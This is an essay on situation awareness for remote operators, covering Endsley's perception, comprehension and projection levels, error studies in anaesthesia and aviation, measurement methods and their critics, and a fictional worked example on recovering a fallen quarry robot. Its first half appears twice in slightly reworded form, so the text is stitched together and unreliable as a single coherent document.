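# Situation awareness and the remote operator: why an alert alone does not tell a person how to recover a failed machine

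## How operators build and lose situation awareness

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's grasp of what is happening in a changing system, what it means and what will happen next. The term developed in military aviation, where pilots used it for the ability to keep track of friends, enemies, fuel and terrain all at once. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, adopted it in the 1980s, and *State-of-Science*, a later review by Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues, shows that the phrase's use in English rose steeply from then on. The term is now also applied to people in control rooms and operating theatres, and to people who look after ships, aircraft and robots from another building or continent.

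Remote operators supervise a machine through transmitted data, without seeing, hearing or feeling it directly, which makes failures harder to handle. When the machine fails, they have to diagnose it, by working out the cause and condition behind the signs of failure, and then recover it, by choosing an action that returns it to safe or normal operation. A mechanic beside a stalled conveyor can smell burnt insulation, feel the heat of the motor housing and see the box wedged under the belt. An operator watching the same conveyor from another city has a motor current reading, a belt speed of zero and an alarm. Even if all three are correct, the operator may still not know whether to restart the motor or keep it off.

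Most discussions of situation awareness start from the work of Mica Endsley, an American engineer who later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force. She defined the term in 1988 and set out a full theory in 1995.

### Perception, comprehension, projection

Endsley's 1988 definition divides situation awareness (SA) into three levels. Level 1 is the perception of elements in the environment "within a volume of time and space", Level 2 is the comprehension of what those elements mean, and Level 3 is the projection of "their status in the near future".

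Suppose an uncrewed cargo vessel is heading north at 12 knots while a supervisor on shore watches its radar, cameras and engine readings. A second ship approaches from the right, heading west at the same speed.

At Level 1, perception, the supervisor notices the echo and reads its position as three nautical miles away, 45 degrees to the right of the bow. Two minutes later the range is 2.4 miles and the bearing is unchanged. The supervisor also needs to know the vessel's own speed and heading, and probably the visibility.

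Comprehension, Level 2, comes from putting these readings together. A shrinking range on a steady bearing means the two ships are on a collision course. Under the international collision regulations, a powered ship with another crossing from its right must keep out of the way, so the cargo vessel has to act. The supervisor has to work out both of these facts, because no single reading on the screen shows either one.

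Level 3, projection, is predicting what will happen next. The ships are closing at about 17 knots (12 times the square root of two), so they will meet a little over ten and a half minutes after the first reading, or about eight and a half minutes after the second. If a laden ship needs four minutes to respond to its rudder and swing clear, the supervisor has less than five minutes after the second reading to decide. Time matters at all three levels because knowing that a hazard exists is much less useful without knowing how soon it will arrive.

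Endsley defines SA as a state of knowledge and calls the activity of acquiring that knowledge situation assessment. What counts as an "element" in the definition depends on the job. An operator can see the colour of the other ship's hull, for example, but almost never needs to know it. Required SA is what an operator needs to know at a given moment, as distinct from what the operator happens to know.

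### What limits the picture, and what gets round the limits

Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) describes attention and working memory as the critical limits on an operator's situation awareness, and mental models and goal-directed behaviour as the main ways to work around them.

Attention comes first because information can't reach the higher levels of situation awareness without it. The visual system picks up movement, colour and flashing across the whole field at once, but reading a number or identifying a ship takes focused attention, which is limited. Experienced operators cope by sampling the displays in a learned circuit, returning more often to whatever changes fast or matters most. A supervisor with one vessel can complete the circuit in a few seconds. With six vessels it takes longer, and each reading is older by the time the supervisor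 returns to it. Stress makes this worse, because people under threat tend to look at fewer things for longer. A loud alarm can draw attention to one element before the operator would next have checked it, but it also takes attention away from whatever the operator was looking at.

The operator holds what they have noticed in working memory, which keeps a handful of items for a few seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing them. A beginner who lacks other resources has to use it to hold the two ranges and the two bearings, recall the rule, estimate the closing speed, compare it with the turning time and choose a manoeuvre. By then the first readings are out of date. Projection suffers most because it needs the results of the other two levels. Wickens (2015), commenting on Endsley's theory in *Situation Awareness*, ties the division between working memory and long-term memory to how fast a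 situation changes, and identifies Level 3 as both important and hard. The link to speed makes sense because facts that stay the same for an hour can settle into long-term memory, while the operator has to keep updating a range that changes every second.

Experts avoid much of this load by using mental models. A mental model is a person's lasting knowledge of how a system works, for example that this hull turns slowly when full, that the engine temperature lags behind the throttle, or that fishing boats wander. Endsley adds schemata, which are stored patterns for typical states of the system. "Crossing from the right on a steady bearing" is a schema for anyone who has stood watch at sea. When the cues match it, the officer knows what the situation means and how it is likely to develop without having to calculate, and often has a practised response ready. *Team cognition in remote maritime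 operations*, a review of research on crews who run ships from shore, describes such models as including future relations in space and time as well as unexpected complications.

Mental models also let operators fill gaps in their information with defaults. A supervisor who learns that the other ship is a passenger ferry can assume a typical speed and level of seamanship and continue reasoning without measuring either. This is useful but a little risky, because defaults look the same as real observations in the supervisor's picture of the situation. A person on the bridge can check a default by glancing out of the window, but a supervisor on shore can check it only if a sensor sends the relevant fact.

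An operator's goals determine which mental model they use and where they look. While the goal is to arrive on schedule, the supervisor attends to speed, fuel and weather. Endsley calls this goal-driven processing. A radar echo is unrelated to the schedule, but once the supervisor notices it, avoiding a collision should become the new goal, with its own model and list of things to check. This is data-driven processing. Good operators keep alternating between the two modes. Someone who works only from goals finishes the fuel calculation while the range to the echo shrinks, and someone who only responds to data reacts to every change on the screen without asking which one matters. Automation also disrupts the alternation, because a person who only watches has fewer immediate goals to guide their attention. This is one part of what researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

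People see and hear what they expect faster and more accurately than what they do not, and they sometimes see and hear it when it is absent. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016), a study of reports that hospital staff had filed anonymously, describes an example from a German hospital. A nurse told an anaesthetist that the next syringe of remifentanil, a strong opioid, was prepared. The label and the drug ampoule lay beside a syringe of clear fluid. The anaesthetist connected the syringe, and within minutes the patient's heart rate and blood pressure rose. The anaesthetist deepened the anaesthesia, without success. The anaesthetist discovered that the syringe contained no remifentanil only when the nurse came back and asked whether the anaesthetist had added the drug.

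The anaesthetist perceived the signs correctly and promptly, and the response suited their most common explanation, that the patient was too lightly anaesthetised. But the anaesthetist took it as fact that remifentanil was running, when this was an assumption about what a colleague meant by "prepared", and so did not consider the true cause.

The last mechanism is the operator's confidence in their picture of the situation, which may not match how accurate that picture is. Endsley and Debra Jones describe the combinations of accuracy and confidence in their handbook *Designing for Situation Awareness* (2012). An operator with the right picture will act if they trust it, but if they doubt it, they will look for more data and may lose the time the picture had saved. An operator who doubts a wrong picture does limited harm, since they are likely to check it. The dangerous case is an operator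 who trusts a wrong picture, because they act at once and have no reason to look again. This happens when an operator mistakes a default for an observation.

### A good picture does not guarantee a good outcome

Endsley's theory treats SA, decision and performance as separate stages, each with its own causes, so a good result does not prove that the supervisor had good SA. A ship may get home even though its supervisor did not know what was going on. Wickens lists this separation of SA from choice or action among the three aspects of the concept that most deserve discussion.

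The shore supervisor can fail at any stage. A supervisor who knows that the ships will meet in eight minutes may still make a poor choice, perhaps from bad training or a bad rule, and order a turn to the left, into the water that the other ship is about to cross. If the supervisor orders the correct turn to the right but the radio link drops the command, the performance fails despite an accurate picture and a good choice. Luck can also produce a good outcome without awareness. The ship of a supervisor who never noticed the echo can arrive on time because the captain of the other ship, who had no duty to give way, got nervous and slowed down.

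Better SA makes a good decision more likely, and a good decision makes a good outcome more likely. Schulz and colleagues go further, calling accurate SA the "indispensable precursor" of correct decisions and actions. Taken literally, that is too strong, since people with a wrong picture sometimes choose the right action for a wrong reason. It is still sound advice for hospitals, which shouldn't rely on such luck.

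The separation between situation awareness and decision-making matters for machines that fail at a distance. Diagnosis is mostly Level 2 work, in which the operator infers the cause from the signs. Recovery is a decision, but it also draws on Level 3, because the operator has to project what each available action would do to the machine in its present condition. Training operators to choose better recoveries will not help much if they lack the facts to tell one failure from another, and even an excellent display will not help an operator who has no acceptable action to take.

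### Where it fails, and how often

Endsley drew up a taxonomy of errors based on the levels of SA. Schulz and colleagues reproduce it with ten entries. In the table below, the patient examples come from their incident reports, and the ship examples extend the case of the shore supervisor.

| Level | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | Data not available | An anaesthetist took over a patient after a "detailed handover" that may have left out the concentrated adrenaline still sitting in the infusion lines |
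| 1 | Data hard to detect | An emergency physician in a noisy intensive care unit did not hear the beeper |
| 1 | Failure to monitor | Staff moved a patient without a monitor and found a systolic blood pressure of 60 on arrival |
| 1 | Misperception | Someone took a bag of hydroxyethyl starch for a similar-looking bag of saline |
| 1 | Memory loss | The anaesthetist in the adrenaline case may have heard about the lines and forgotten |
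| 2, comprehension | No mental model, or an incomplete one | A new supervisor does not know that a steady bearing means collision |
| 2 | Wrong mental model | Intensive care staff used an unfamiliar syringe pump and gave a large dose by accident |
| 2 | Over-reliance on default values | A nurse prepared ketamine at the usual strength for sedation, 50 mg/ml, when the order called for 1 mg/ml |
| 3, projection | No mental model, or an incomplete one | The supervisor sees the collision coming but cannot estimate how long the ship takes to turn |
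| 3 | Over-projection of current trends | The supervisor assumes that a trawler will hold its course because it has held it so far |

Errors of comprehension are the easiest to misread from outside, because the person had the facts. During one lung operation in the German collection, a suction catheter lay too deep in the breathing tube. The surgeon's stapler fixed it in place, and the team had to open the chest to remove it. The anaesthetist had inserted the catheter and presumably knew that the surgeon would use a stapler. The reviewers thought the anaesthetist failed to connect the two facts because the catheter had always come out without trouble in earlier operations.

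Jones and Endsley (1996), in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, applied the taxonomy to reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential American scheme through which pilots and controllers report their own mishaps. They classified about 76% of the SA errors as Level 1, 20% as Level 2 and a little over 3% as Level 3. The largest single category, about 35% of the total, was failure to monitor or observe available data.

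The hospital study casts doubt on the conclusion people often draw from these figures, that SA is mainly a matter of getting operators to notice things. Schulz and colleagues found an SA error in 163 of 200 consecutive eligible cases, or 81.5%. Perception errors occurred in 38% of the 200 cases, comprehension errors in 31.5% and projection errors in 12%. As shares of the SA errors alone, which is how Jones and Endsley count, the figures are roughly 47%, 39% and 15%. Comprehension and projection together make up more than half of the errors in the hospital reports and under a quarter in the aviation reports. Perhaps anaesthetists misunderstand more and overlook less than pilots, but the two groups of researchers may also have classified errors differently.

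There is some reason to doubt the boundaries between the levels. Two experts coded every German case independently, using the same definitions and texts, before discussing their differences. They agreed on whether an SA error had occurred in 90% of cases, but on its level in only 66.9%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from zero for chance to one for perfect agreement, was 0.69 for the first judgement and 0.48 for the second. Their coding rule also favours perception errors, because when linked errors occurred at several levels, they recorded only the most basic. For example, if nobody attached a pulse oximeter and a doctor then failed to realise that the patient was short of oxygen, they counted the case as a perception error.

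The reports limit the analysis more than the coders do. A report contains only what its writer noticed, remembered and thought worth telling. In the German system, trained staff then edit each one, removing blame, identifying details and anything that seems unimportant. Nobody can go back and ask what the anaesthetist believed when connecting the syringe. The reviewers acknowledge this uncertainty in their notes, writing "assumingly" in case after case, and in the adrenaline case they could not tell whether information was missing or had been forgotten. A designer needs to know which, because missing information calls for a better handover and forgotten information calls for a reminder.

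Such collections are useful because they can prove that errors of each kind occur, and in recognisable circumstances. They cannot supply rates, because nobody knows how many similar errors went unreported or did no harm. They also cannot show that an SA error caused an incident, because they contain no comparison group of uneventful operations in which somebody may have been equally mistaken. Schulz and colleagues found no relation between the level of the error and the reporter's experience, although the theory ties Level 2 and Level 3 errors to immature mental models. This null result deserves more attention than it gets, and it may count against the theory. I would be slow to conclude that it does, because the experience variable records only whether the reporter had more or less than five years in the job, and the reporter may not be the person who made the error.

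## How operators build and lose situation awareness

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's grasp of what is happening in a changing system, what it means and what will happen next. The term comes from military aviation, where pilots used it for the ability to keep track of friends, enemies, fuel and terrain at once. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, adopted it in the 1980s, and *State-of-Science*, a later review by Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues, shows that use of the phrase in English rose steeply from then on. The term now also applies to people in control rooms and operating theatres, and to people who look after ships, aircraft and robots from another building or continent.

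Remote monitoring means supervising a machine through transmitted data, without seeing, hearing or feeling it directly. This makes it harder to respond when the machine fails. The supervisor has to work out the cause and condition behind the signs of failure (diagnosis), then choose an action that returns the machine to safe or normal operation (recovery). A mechanic beside a stalled conveyor can smell burnt insulation, feel the heat of the motor housing and see the box wedged under the belt. Someone watching the same conveyor from another city has a motor current reading, a belt speed of zero and an alarm. Even if all three are correct, that person may not be able to tell whether to restart the motor or keep it off.

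Most discussions of situation awareness start from the work of Mica Endsley, an American engineer who was later chief scientist of the US Air Force. She defined the term in 1988 and set out a full theory in 1995.

### Perception, comprehension, projection

Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness (SA) has three levels. At Level 1 a person perceives the elements of a situation, at Level 2 the person understands what they mean, and at Level 3 the person projects "their status in the near future".

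Suppose an uncrewed cargo vessel is heading north at 12 knots while a supervisor on shore watches its radar, cameras and engine readings. A second ship approaches from the right, heading west at the same speed.

At Level 1, perception, the supervisor notices the echo and reads its position, three nautical miles away and 45 degrees to the right of the bow. Two minutes later the range is 2.4 miles and the bearing has not changed. The supervisor also needs to know the vessel's own speed and heading, and probably the visibility.

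Comprehension, Level 2, comes from putting these readings together. A shrinking range on a steady bearing means the two ships are on a collision course. Under the international collision regulations, a powered ship with another crossing from its right must keep out of the way, so the cargo vessel has to act. The supervisor has to work out both of these facts, because no single reading on the screen shows either one.

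At Level 3, projection, the supervisor estimates how soon the ships would meet. Knowing that a hazard exists is much less useful without this estimate. The gap closes at about 17 knots (12 times the square root of two), so the ships would meet a little over ten and a half minutes after the first reading, or about eight and a half minutes after the second. If a laden ship needs four minutes to respond to its rudder and swing clear, the supervisor has less than five minutes after the second reading to decide.

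Endsley defines SA as a state of knowledge, and calls the activity of acquiring that knowledge situation assessment. What counts as an "element" in her definition depends on the job. The colour of another ship's hull, for example, is easy to see but almost always irrelevant. Required SA is what an operator needs to know at a given moment, which may differ from what the operator does know.

### What limits the picture, and what gets round the limits

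Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) describes attention and working memory as the critical limits on an operator's situation awareness, and mental models and goal-directed behaviour as the main ways to work around them.

Situation awareness starts with attention, because nothing reaches its higher levels without it. The visual system picks up movement, colour and flashing across the whole field, but reading a number or identifying a ship takes focused attention, which is limited. Experienced operators therefore sample their displays in a learned circuit, returning more often to whatever changes fast or matters most. A supervisor with one vessel can complete the circuit in a few seconds. With six vessels it takes longer, so each reading is older by the time the supervisor returns to it. Stress makes this worse because people under threat tend to look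 at fewer things, and for longer. A loud alarm can bring one element to the operator's attention before the circuit reaches it, but it also draws attention away from whatever the operator was looking at.

Working memory can hold only a few of the things the operator has noticed, and only for seconds unless the operator keeps rehearsing them. A beginner must use working memory to hold the two ranges and the two bearings, recall the rule, estimate the closing speed, compare it with the turning time and choose a manoeuvre. By then the first readings are out of date. Projection suffers most because it needs the results of the other two levels. In a commentary on Endsley's work, Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, ties the division between working memory and long-term memory to how fast a situation changes, and identifies Level 3, projection, as both important and hard. The link to speed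 makes sense because facts that stay the same for an hour can enter long-term memory, while a range that changes every second needs constant refreshing.

Experts avoid much of this load by using mental models. A mental model is a person's lasting knowledge of how a system works, for example that this hull turns slowly when full, that the engine temperature lags behind the throttle, or that fishing boats wander. Endsley adds schemata, which are stored patterns for typical states of the system. "Crossing from the right on a steady bearing" is a schema for anyone who has stood watch at sea. When the cues match it, the officer recognises both what the situation means and how it will probably develop, without calculation, and often has a practised response ready. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that applies the three levels to remote ship operators, describes such models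 as including future relations in space and time as well as unexpected complications.

Mental models also fill gaps in what an operator knows. A supervisor who learns that the other ship is a passenger ferry can assume a default speed and level of seamanship without measuring either. These defaults are useful but a little risky, because in the supervisor's picture of the situation they look the same as real observations. Someone on the bridge can check a default by glancing out of the window, but a supervisor on shore can check it only if a sensor sends the relevant information.

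An operator's goals determine which model they use and where they look. A supervisor whose goal is to arrive on schedule uses goal-driven attention to monitor speed, fuel and weather. The radar echo is unrelated to the schedule, but once the supervisor notices it, the goal should change to avoiding a collision, which requires a different model and different checks. In this case, the data determine the goal. Good operators keep alternating between the two, because someone who works only from goals continues calculating fuel as the radar contact gets closer, while someone who only reacts to data checks every flicker on the screen without considering which one matters. Automation can also upset this balance, because people who watch a machine do the task lose SA and skill. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

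People see and hear what they expect faster and more accurately than what they do not expect, and they sometimes see and hear it when it is absent. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016), a study of reports filed anonymously by hospital staff, includes an example from a German hospital. A nurse told an anaesthetist that the next syringe of remifentanil, a strong opioid, was prepared. The label and the drug ampoule lay beside a syringe of clear fluid. The anaesthetist connected the syringe, and within minutes the patient's heart rate and blood pressure rose. The anaesthetist deepened the anaesthesia, without success. The syringe contained no remifentanil, which emerged only when the nurse came back and asked whether the anaesthetist had added the drug.

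The anaesthetist perceived the signs correctly, and the response suited their most common explanation, that the patient was too lightly anaesthetised. But the anaesthetist had assumed that a colleague who said "prepared" meant the remifentanil was running. The anaesthetist treated this assumption as a fact and so did not consider the true cause.

An operator's confidence in their picture of a situation may not match its accuracy. Endsley and Debra Jones's handbook *Designing for Situation Awareness* (2012) describes the possible combinations. An operator who has the right picture and trusts it will act. An operator who has the right picture but doubts it will look for more data and may lose time needed to act. An operator who doubts a wrong picture is likely to check it, which limits the harm. A wrong picture held with confidence is dangerous because the operator acts at once and has no reason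 to look again. Operators end up in this state when they mistake defaults for observations.

### A good picture does not guarantee a good outcome

In Endsley's theory, SA, decision and performance are separate stages, each with its own causes, so a ship's safe return does not prove that its supervisor knew what was going on. Wickens, who strongly endorses the concept of SA, also singles out the distinction between SA and choice or action for discussion.

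The shore supervisor can fail at any stage. A supervisor who knows that the ships will meet in eight minutes may still order a turn to the left, into the water that the other ship is about to cross. The supervisor understood the situation but chose badly, perhaps because of bad training. If the supervisor orders the correct turn to the right but the radio link drops the command, the performance fails despite an accurate picture and a good choice. A supervisor can also succeed by luck. Even if the supervisor never noticed the echo, the ship can arrive on time because the captain of the other ship, who had no duty to give way, got nervous and slowed down.

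Better SA makes a good decision more likely, which in turn makes a good outcome more likely. Schulz and colleagues make a stronger claim, calling accurate SA the "indispensable precursor" of correct decisions and actions. Taken literally, this goes too far, because people with a wrong picture of the situation sometimes choose the right action for a wrong reason. It is still sound advice for hospitals, since they should not rely on luck.

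When a remote machine fails, diagnosis is mostly Level 2 situation awareness, because the operator has to work out the cause from the signs. Recovery is a decision, and it also draws on Level 3, because the operator has to project what each available action would do to the machine in its present condition. Training people to choose better recoveries will not help much if they lack the facts to tell one failure from another, and an excellent display does not help an operator who has no acceptable action to take.

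### Where it fails, and how often

Endsley drew up a taxonomy that groups errors by the level of SA at which they occur. Schulz and colleagues reproduce it with ten entries. In the table below, the patient examples come from their incident reports, and the ship examples extend the case of the shore supervisor.

| Level | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | Data not available | An anaesthetist took over a patient after a "detailed handover" that may have left out the concentrated adrenaline still sitting in the infusion lines |
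| 1 | Data hard to detect | An emergency physician did not hear the beeper over the noise of an intensive care unit |
| 1 | Failure to monitor | Staff moved a patient without a monitor and found a systolic blood pressure of 60 on arrival |
| 1 | Misperception | Someone took hydroxyethyl starch for saline, which looks similar |
| 1 | Memory loss | The anaesthetist in the adrenaline case may have heard about the lines and forgotten |
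| 2, comprehension | No mental model, or an incomplete one | A new supervisor does not know that a steady bearing means collision |
| 2 | Wrong mental model | Intensive care staff used an unfamiliar type of syringe pump and gave a large dose by accident |
| 2 | Over-reliance on default values | A nurse prepared ketamine at the usual strength for sedation, 50 mg/ml, when the order called for 1 mg/ml |
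| 3, projection | No mental model, or an incomplete one | The supervisor sees the collision coming but cannot estimate how long the ship takes to turn |
| 3 | Over-projection of current trends | The supervisor assumes that a trawler will hold its course because it has held it so far |

Errors of comprehension are the easiest for outsiders to misread, because the person had the facts. During one lung operation in the German collection, a suction catheter lay too deep in the breathing tube. The surgeon's stapler fixed it in place, and the team had to open the chest to remove it. The anaesthetist had inserted the catheter and presumably knew that the surgeon would use a stapler. In the reviewers' interpretation, the anaesthetist did not connect the two facts because the catheter had always come out without trouble in earlier operations.

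In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, Jones and Endsley (1996) applied the taxonomy to reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential American scheme through which pilots and controllers report mishaps. They placed about 76% of the SA errors at Level 1, 20% at Level 2 and a little over 3% at Level 3. Failure to monitor or observe data was the largest single category, at about 35% of all SA errors.

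The hospital study casts some doubt on the idea, suggested by figures like these, that SA is mainly a matter of getting operators to notice things. Schulz and colleagues took 200 consecutive eligible cases and found an SA error in 163 of them, or 81.5%. They report perception errors in 38% of all 200 cases, comprehension errors in 31.5% and projection errors in 12%. As shares of the SA errors alone, which is how Jones and Endsley count, these come to roughly 47%, 39% and 15%. Comprehension and projection errors together make up more than half of the SA errors in the hospital reports and under a quarter in the aviation reports. Anaesthetists may misunderstand more and overlook less than pilots, or the two groups of researchers may have classified errors differently.

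There is some reason to doubt the boundaries between the levels. Two experts independently coded every German case, using the same definitions and texts. Before they reconsidered their ratings, they agreed in 90% of cases on whether an SA error had occurred, but in only 66.9% on its level. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (zero is chance, one is perfect agreement), was 0.69 for the first judgement and 0.48 for the second. Their coding rule also favours perception, because they recorded only the most basic level when linked errors occurred at several. If nobody used a pulse oximeter and a clinician then failed to realise that the patient was short of oxygen, they coded the case as a perception error.

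The reports limit what can be learned more than the coders do. A report contains what its writer noticed, remembered and thought worth telling. In the German system, trained staff then edit each one, removing blame, identifying details and anything that seems unimportant. Nobody can go back and ask what the anaesthetist believed when connecting the syringe. The reviewers acknowledge this by writing "assumingly" in case after case, and in the adrenaline case they could not tell whether information was missing or had been forgotten. A designer needs to know which it was, because missing information calls for a better handover, and forgotten information for a reminder.

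Such collections can prove that errors of each kind occur, and in recognisable circumstances. They cannot show how often these errors occur, because nobody knows how many similar errors went unreported or did no harm. Nor can they show that an SA error caused an incident, since they contain no comparison group of uneventful operations in which somebody may have been equally mistaken. Schulz and colleagues found no relation between the level of the error and work experience, although the theory ties Level 2 and Level 3 errors partly to inexperience. This is at most weak evidence against the theory, because the form asked only whether the person reporting had more or less than five years in the job, and that person was not necessarily the one who made the error.

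### Measuring what an operator knows

A better test would measure what the operator understands during the task, before anyone knows the outcome. Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to do this. The researcher first analyses the job to list what an operator needs to know for each goal, then turns the list into questions at all three levels. The operator works through a simulated scenario until the researcher freezes it at an unpredictable moment and blanks the screens. The researcher might then ask the shore supervisor to mark every ship within five miles of the supervised ship on an empty chart, and to say which of them it must give way to and which will pass within half a mile of it in the next ten minutes. The researcher scores each answer right or wrong against the simulator's record, within a set tolerance, and restarts the scenario.

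The method is strong because it checks operators' answers against a record of the actual situation. An operator who has missed a ship gets the question about it wrong, even if they feel well informed.

The weaknesses of this method come from freezing the simulation and blanking the screens while operators answer questions. It needs a simulator, because nobody can pause a real ship or patient in mid-crisis. The freeze also interrupts the work, and the questions may tip operators off about what to watch. Endsley tested for this in air-combat simulations and found that the stops had no measurable effect on how the pilots fought. A more serious concern is that operators must answer from memory. An operator who doesn't memorize ranges but knows where to find them will score badly, although that habit may be sound in real work. Francis Durso and colleagues developed a method that leaves the displays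 on and times the answers, so operators get credit for knowing where to look. However, they must handle the questions and traffic at the same time.

Self-rating is far cheaper. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, SART, which R. M. Taylor developed with British aircrew and published in 1990, asks operators to score ten aspects of a task from one to seven after they finish it. Three concern the demands of the situation, such as its complexity. Four concern the supply of attention, such as concentration and spare capacity. Three concern understanding, including the quality of the information. The researcher adds up each group and computes

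SA = understanding − (demand − supply).

Suppose one supervisor notices the crossing ship, works hard and rates demand at 12, supply at 20 and understanding at 15. The score is 15 − (12 − 20), or 23. A second supervisor in the same scenario never notices the ship, has a quiet watch and rates demand at 6, supply at 20 and understanding at 18. That supervisor scores 32, nine points higher, despite missing the danger.

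Although the example is invented, the problem is real, because people cannot rate their ignorance of things they do not know about. Ratings given after a task also reflect how well it seemed to go. When Endsley and colleagues gave both instruments to the same pilots in 1998, the SART scores did not correlate with the SAGAT scores, but they did correlate with the pilots' confidence. SART probably measures how hard-pressed and confident operators feel, which is still worth knowing. A high SART score with a low SAGAT score should worry a designer more than low scores on both, because overconfidence makes an operator with a wrong picture less likely to correct it.

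### The quarrel over the concept

Researchers have criticized the concept of SA almost since they began using it. In 1991, Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots lose track of cockpit automation, called it a critical but ill-defined phenomenon. They later suggested treating it as a label for a range of mental activities rather than a thing in its own right. *State-of-Science* acknowledges that no definition is universally accepted and that the topic is unusually contentious. It also points out that workload, trust, mental models and safety have the same problem, which weakens the criticism somewhat. A vague concept can still be useful if someone defines it for a given task, as a list of SAGAT questions does.

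John Flach raised a more damaging objection in 1995, that explaining errors by loss of SA is circular. Investigators infer that a pilot lost SA because the pilot did the wrong thing, then use the loss of SA to explain why the pilot did the wrong thing. This adds nothing to the fact of the error. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has written at length on accident investigation, takes the objection further. After a crash, investigators know which of a thousand facts turned out to matter. They compare this knowledge with what the crew had in mind and call the difference "loss of situation awareness". But the crew experienced no loss, because what they were aware of made sense to them at the time. Dekker argues that the phrase replaces an inquiry into why it made sense and leaves the blame with the crew.

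This is true of much accident writing, and it also applies to the hospital study. Schulz and colleagues began each case by identifying the critical action, then asked whether poor SA lay behind it. Anyone who starts from a mistake and looks for a gap in knowledge will usually find one, so the 81.5% figure is less impressive than it looks.

Measuring SA before the outcome avoids this circularity, however. In an air-combat simulation that Endsley reported in 1990, pilots who could report an enemy aircraft during a freeze were about three times as likely to shoot it down later. Because the measurement came first, the prediction could have failed. Flach's argument therefore applies much less to measuring SA in experiments than to using it to explain accidents, where no freeze took place.

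Other critics disagree with Endsley about where SA resides. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues have argued since 2006 that it belongs to a whole system of people and equipment. Each part holds different information, and SA depends on the right information reaching the right part in time. Stanton and Salmon conclude that systems, rather than individuals, lose SA. They build on the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who described how an airliner's crew sets small markers round the airspeed dial before landing, so that the cockpit as a whole keeps track of the speeds and neither pilot has to. For the uncrewed vessel, the system includes the radar, the software that filters out small echoes, the satellite link, the screen and the supervisor. If the filter removes a fishing boat, then on this view an investigator who asks what the supervisor failed to notice is examining the wrong component.

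Flach (2015), in *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!*, traces the disagreement to a more basic question about how mind and world are related. One tradition studies structures in the mind and ends up treating mind and world as two separate systems. The other, which he favours, studies how the mind adapts to the demands of situations and treats the two as a single system. Flach thinks an account of awareness that includes little about the situation omits half its subject. He credits Endsley's model with setting the terms of the current debate.

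Endsley replied to critics of her model twice in 2015. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* she argued that their criticisms rest on misreadings. Operators can move back and forth between the three levels, so an operator who projects a collision will go back and look for the other ship's heading. Goals direct attention in the model, so it is not purely data-driven. Operators also constantly draw on displays and colleagues, so the model is not confined to what happens in the head. But she sees no sense in ascribing awareness to a dial, because a dial does not understand anything. For groups, she already had a concept of team SA, defined as the degree to which each member has the SA that his or her own responsibilities require. Her second reply, *Final Reflections*, answered the commentaries on the first. Some critics were still not satisfied, and one objection was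 that her own diagram shows the environment as a single arrow pointing into a box.

Endsley is right that her 1995 model includes goals, feedback and system design, but her critics have the stronger case on accidents. A remote operator learns about the machine only through sensors, software, a link and a screen, and a fact can be lost at any of those points before the operator has a chance to notice or remember it. Someone must still choose how to recover the machine, and the three levels describe what that person needs to have in mind to choose well. But saying that "the operator lost situation awareness" explains very little until someone has traced which fact was missing and where it was lost.

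## "Robot tipped": what a one-line alert leaves undecided

When a robot falls over far from its operator, the operator has only a few ways to recover it, and some of them can wreck it. This makes it a simple case for tracing how a missing fact affects the operator's choice. The following example and all its numbers are fictional.

A four-legged robot inspects a quarry at night, walking along concrete roads and soft earth banks. Its operator, who is two hours' drive away, sees the message "robot tipped" appear on a screen. This is a bare alert, a message that names an abnormal state but doesn't give the cause, the robot's surroundings or what is likely to happen next. Past falls at the quarry had three causes. The robot may have slipped on the concrete and be undamaged (probability 0.5), fallen at the edge of a bank (0.3), or broken a leg (0.2).

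The operator can order the robot to self-right (swing its legs to roll itself back over), send a second robot to drag it clear, or have a technician drive out. The table gives the cost of each choice in units that combine repairs, lost work and travel.

| Recovery | Slip (0.5) | Edge (0.3) | Broken leg (0.2) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-right | 1 | 20 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Drag it clear | 10 | 3 | 12 | 8.3 |
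| Send a person | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

Self-righting does almost no harm on concrete, but at an edge it rolls the robot down the bank, and with a broken leg it makes the break worse. Dragging does little harm on soft earth, but it scrapes cameras and joints on concrete and tears at a broken leg. The technician costs the same whatever has happened. The expected cost of a recovery is the sum of its costs under each cause, each multiplied by the probability of that cause. For self-righting this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.5.

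Sending a person is the best choice, but only by 0.3 over dragging and 0.5 over self-righting. A small change in the probabilities can change which action is best. If the chance of a slip is 0.55 and the other two shrink in proportion, to 0.27 and 0.18, self-righting has the lowest average, 7.75. Nobody knows the probability of each cause of a fall in a quarry to within five percentage points, so the alert gives the operator almost no reason to prefer one action. An operator who works out the table correctly still averages 8.0.

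### What a photograph is worth

An operator who knew the cause would choose self-righting after a slip, dragging at an edge and the technician for a broken leg. The expected cost would then be 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.0. The saving of 5.0 is the value of perfect information, the most the operator should give up to learn the cause before choosing.

Partial information can be worth nearly as much as complete information. Suppose the robot sends one photograph. After a slip it shows clear concrete and four straight legs. After either of the other accidents it shows a dark tangle, so the operator can rule out a slip but can't tell an edge from a broken leg. Half the time, the operator sees concrete and self-rights the robot at a cost of 1. Otherwise, the probabilities of 0.3 for an edge and 0.2 for a broken leg are rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4 so that they add up to one. Dragging then costs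 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 12 = 6.6 on average, compared with 8 for the technician and 16 for self-righting. The expected cost with the photograph is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6.6 = 3.8, which saves 4.2 of the 5.0 that complete information would save.

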